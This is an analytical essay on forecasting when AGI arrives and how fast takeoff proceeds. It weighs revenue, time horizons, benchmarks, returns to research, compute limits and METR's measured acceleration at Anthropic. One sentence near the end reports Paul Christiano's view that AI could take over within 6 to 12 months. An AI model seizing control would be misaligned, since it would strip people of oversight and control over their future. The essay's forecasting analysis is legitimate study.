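Evidence that AGI will arrive early makes a forecaster who associates early arrival with a fast takeoff expect a faster one, and a forecaster who associates it with a slow takeoff expect a slower one. Even certainty that AGI will be early would raise the first forecaster's probability of a fast takeoff only to 60%, and lower the second's only to 40%.

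Evidence about speed also changes forecasts of arrival, because the two are correlated. Suppose new evidence is three times as likely under a fast takeoff as under a slow one, whatever the arrival date. Both forecasters then raise their probability of a fast takeoff from 45% to 71%. The forecaster who considers a fast takeoff more likely if AI arrives early also raises the probability of early arrival from 50% to 58%, while the other lowers it from 50% to 47%.

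Holding the date fixed prevents double counting. For the forecaster with the early-fast pattern, most fast worlds are early, so anything more common in early worlds is also more common in fast ones. The arrival news above is about 1.35 times as likely in that forecaster's fast worlds as in the slow ones, although it has no direct bearing on speed. Someone who updated on arrival and then also applied the factor of 1.35 to speed would count the same news twice.

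### Evidence mainly about arrival

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another tenfold, and the faster one starts with a fifth of their combined revenue, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, even though neither company has sped up.

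Rising revenue shows that AI is becoming more useful to customers, which makes early AGI more likely. But once AI does all AI research, the speed of progress depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next one, and sales don't measure that. Revenue also pays for chips, as Todd points out, so it is weakly linked to speed through the growth of computing power.

Coding time horizons are better evidence about arrival. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made early in 2026, that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released that model two and a half months after one with a horizon of about five hours. Although the post does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, the estimate was already half the level forecast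 for the end of the year.

METR measures its time horizon on tasks that people have already done and whose results a grader can check, but a research AI would have to find improvements that nobody has found. The time horizon could rise just as steeply whether those improvements were plentiful or scarce, so it is evidence about when advanced AI arrives but not about how fast the transition goes.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt uses this kind of evidence to raise the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Greenblatt expects AI to reach time horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Much of AI research is harder to check or needs more new ideas, so strong results on these tasks are weak evidence about how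 long takeoff would last once AI has automated coding.

Benchmark scores have also been rising faster. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an overview of its forecasting work, summarises an April 2026 study that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The study attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method can lift scores for a while without making later discoveries any easier, so this acceleration too is mainly evidence about arrival. Such evidence may also become scarcer, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

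A benchmark can inform forecasts of takeoff speed if it tests a skill that drives takeoff. P-Zero's evaluation of research taste is an example, because how fast taste improves helps determine b in the AI Futures Model.

Revenue, time horizons and benchmarks overlap as evidence, because a single strong model raises all three at once. If each favoured early arrival three to one and they were independent, together they would favour it 27 to one. Because they overlap, the combined figure should be much closer to three to one.

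### Evidence mainly about speed: returns to research

The most direct evidence about speed is how quickly research gets harder as software improves. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all of the research and hardware stays fixed. When software doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so each doubling takes

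2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. The formula has the same form as the one for b, with r in place of m/β, and Lifland's median case corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

Forethought's examples start from a software doubling time of one month:

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
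| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Even with an r of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought compares this to a year of current progress from all sources, including new hardware. Evidence that r is below 1 therefore makes an explosion less likely, but the first year could still be eventful.

The best data on r come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Forethought raises the range to roughly 1 to 4 because these figures measure only efficiency and leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and an AI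 working on fixed hardware would not. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, each takes about 30% less time. The evidence is compatible with progress either slowing down or speeding up, and Epoch AI's overview describes the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realise.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an explosion is unlikely, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives Moore's law as an example. Forethought accepts that ideas get harder to find, and r measures how much harder. Thorstad and Forethought disagree about whether better AI makes up for this. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

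r also depends somewhat on the arrival date, because it has to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits. Forethought argues that if full automation comes sooner, r will have had less time to fall, so an explosion is more likely. This is another reason to expect earlier arrival to go with a faster transition.

### Can labour replace experiments?

An AI company could soon have far more researchers than it has chips for their experiments. Greenblatt has tried to estimate whether progress would accelerate anyway, and gives it a chance of about 50%. A reader corrected the original calculation, and the corrected version starts from three rough historical rates: software became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while computing grew fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold. Greenblatt also guesses that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would progress 2.5 times more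 slowly. This implies a weight of 0.4 for computing and 0.6 for labour, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Progress accelerates on fixed hardware if the following ratio is above 1:

(0.6 × ln 3.5) / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The denominator is the growth of research inputs, and the 0.6 on top is there because only labour would grow during the explosion.

The answer depends heavily on two of the guesses. The first is that doubling training efficiency doubles the work that AI can do. But a more efficient developer can also train a smarter AI, and Greenblatt later thought that the gain in work might be closer to the square of the gain in efficiency, which would double the ratio to 1.8. The second is how much researchers would slow down with less computing power. If a tenth of the computing power would slow them fourfold, the weight on computing rises to 0.6 and the ratio falls back to just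 under 1. A company could learn a lot about takeoff speed by cutting some research teams' computing budgets and measuring how much the teams slowed down.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the same question by imagining a company that has to fit a year of research into a week, with fewer researchers but enough extra chips to do the same total amount of computing. If this company would discover much less than today's companies do in a year, then time and labour matter a great deal, and a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers should discover much more. The inference about the AI company is weaker, because losing nearly all its thinking time could cripple a company even if a fiftyfold gain might be mostly wasted once experiments became the bottleneck.

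Greenblatt's forecast leaves wide uncertainty about speed even when the arrival date is fixed. If full automation arrives in about 2029, the median forecast is that effective compute grows by 6 orders of magnitude in the first year afterward, or about five years of progress at the recent rate. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2.5 to 12 orders of magnitude.

### Steps that take time

A software improvement may help little until a company has trained a new model with it, and training a leading model can take months. Forethought argues that this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In its example, a training run takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient, so developers could train a system ten times as large in effective terms in a third of the time, about 20 days. The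 share of recent efficiency gains that companies have used to shorten training runs, rather than enlarge them, would be good evidence on this.

Research also has steps that can't run side by side. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models overlook this. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there are already. But an experiment consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work. This limits how many researchers can be useful at any time, though better coordination tools and faster chips raise the limit.

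In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly that limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed hardware.

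Hardly anyone has measured this limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, for example to train a small language model more efficiently. If ten thousand agents got little further than a thousand, a forecaster should expect a longer takeoff, whether it starts in 2028 or in 2040. But AI agents can share their code and results instantly, so replacing human researchers with them might suddenly raise the limit a lot. Trammell expects such a jump and does not claim that the limit will necessarily delay an explosion.

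Lead times for chips matter most if software can't sustain a takeoff by itself. A two-year factory upgrade doesn't lengthen a takeoff that finishes in one year, but it could account for most of the length of a takeoff that stalls until more hardware arrives.

### Measured speedup of AI research

In November 2026 forecasters got their first detailed outside measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According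 to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

A speedup of this kind suggests earlier arrival because the company reaches AGI sooner. It is also evidence for a faster transition, since it shows AI labour accelerating progress despite limited computing power for experiments. If experiments were a severe bottleneck, extra labour would have achieved little.

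Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for growth in effective compute to double. If training compute and better software each used to supply half of that growth, software progress has to triple. If software supplied two thirds, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working about 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

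Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12, close to the figure of 10, but this agreement should add little confidence. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging such speedups.

Suppose a forecaster judges that METR's finding is three times as likely if AGI is early and, for any given date, twice as likely if takeoff will be fast. The weights are then 6 for early and fast, 3 for early and slow, 2 for late and fast, and 1 for late and slow. A forecaster with the early-fast pattern moves from 45% to 69% on a fast takeoff, and one with the early-slow pattern moves from 45% to 60%. If the finding had been evidence only about arrival, the early-slow forecaster would have moved down to 42.5%. Evidence that bears directly on speed can easily outweigh the correlation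 between arrival and speed.

The factor of two for speed depends on METR's 80% figure. If a new training method had caused most of the acceleration, the finding, like the benchmark results, would mainly be evidence about arrival. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

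The size of the speedup is uncertain too. METR's main estimate is 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 estimate may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

A speedup also doesn't reveal r, because the pace of progress could double now and still slow down later if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR looked for signs of this and found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Lorica adds that this conclusion covers only the next year, which may be too short to include the later part of a takeoff.

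### Growth of computing power

Faster growth in computing power allows larger training runs and more experiments, so it makes takeoff earlier and shorter, as in the uncertain-growth case of the small model. Evidence about chip supply, data centres and investment is therefore relevant to forecasts of both arrival and speed.

Lead times are an important part of this evidence. Epoch AI estimates that if every tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the time needed to build more, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies can give them a larger share of their existing chips. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs would therefore notice the slowdown late.

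A slowdown affects late takeoffs more than early ones, so a forecaster who has just moved their forecast for the start of takeoff to 2027 should rely less on long-range chip forecasts when estimating how long takeoff will last.

METR's finding about training compute also affects which quantity a forecaster should revise. If progress is unexpectedly fast because AI is accelerating it, a forecaster using the small model should raise the estimate of m, the factor by which AI multiplies growth, and leave g, the growth rate without AI's help, unchanged. In that case, some of AI's help has evidently come before the start milestone, which the small model doesn't allow for.

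### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The project's forecasts changed four times in a year, in response to different kinds of evidence. In December 2025, its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it. The new model's takeoffs were also slower. Weaker effects of automation can explain both changes, because AI would speed up research less both before takeoff starts and during it.

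Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would start later and take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid 2029. This calculation assumes the early-fast pattern, because it applies the same factor to the wait before takeoff and to the takeoff itself. But the measured pace reflects events in 2025, before any takeoff. It is good evidence about arrival, but it is evidence about speed only if whatever slowed progress in 2025 would also slow AI that was doing the research itself.

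In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, but the forecast takeoff became slower because the forecasters simulated the time needed to retrain models. These changes don't show that earlier arrival goes with slower takeoff, because the forecasters had learned something about arrival and separately added a delay to takeoff that would apply whenever it began.

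The METR report changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts much more. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November 2026. On this measure, reality was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although it had been behind the scenario on most others.

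Filtering the model's simulated histories to match the measured speedup for November updates arrival and takeoff together, so no one has to decide which of them the evidence concerns. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in the filtered histories was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the median later, because histories that match only the November figure usually have speedups that grow even faster.

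Filtering works badly when the model gave the evidence such a low probability, because the few histories that match the evidence depend on the model's most extreme assumptions. The low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model's structure and 10% confident in an alternative that gave the speedup a 40% chance instead of 4%. After seeing the speedup, the forecaster should be about 53% confident in the alternative. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

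They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and using staff reports of their speedup gives mid 2028. These methods leave out the further acceleration that automation would cause, so their rough agreement supports the arrival date but not a forecast of how fast the transition goes.

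The project relied more on the filtered model and its own judgment to forecast what comes afterwards. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If that happens and the superhuman AI researcher also arrives in 2027, as they expect, the step between the two would take less than a year.

Others also changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many people remain sceptical, including Tadepalli, who doubts that faster AI research would quickly produce expertise in other fields. This doubt concerns speed, and someone could share it while accepting every number in the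 METR report.

### Once takeoff has started

Once AI reaches the start milestone, the start date is known, and the forecaster needs only one part of the joint forecast, the distribution of takeoff durations for that date. In the first table, the forecaster with the early-fast pattern now has a 60% chance of a fast takeoff if the start was early. Further news about revenue or time horizons can change this probability only if it is direct evidence about the duration. The distinction between end-dated and start-dated forecasts also stops mattering, because with a fixed start, each extra year of takeoff makes the end a year later.

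It may not be obvious when a start milestone has passed. Anthropic sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In November 2026 it said that it might reach this threshold imminently, while Cotra interpreted the METR report as meaning that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a related early warning threshold. Forecasters who use a start milestone like these should give a probability that it has already passed, and forecast duration separately for the cases where it has and hasn't.

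The time since takeoff began is evidence of how long it will last. Suppose takeoff was equally likely to last one, two, five or ten years, an average of four and a half. After 18 months without superintelligence, the one-year case is ruled out and the remaining cases average about 5.7 years. That leaves an expected 4.2 years to go, only slightly less than at the start. If companies or governments have deliberately slowed the work, the months spent under those limits should count for less as evidence of a slow takeoff, because the limits would also have kept a fast one from finishing.

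The forecaster can also begin to measure acceleration directly. If AI's speedup of research takes six months to double and then five months to double again, the ratio is 0.83. If that ratio held, all the later doublings would fit within three years of the start. But if the second measurement were one month too short, the true ratio would be 1, which means steady exponential growth with no explosion. New chips could also have caused part of the improvement. The first two doublings are unlikely to show how long takeoff will last, and in a fast takeoff much of the time to act on the answer will have passed by the fourth or fifth.
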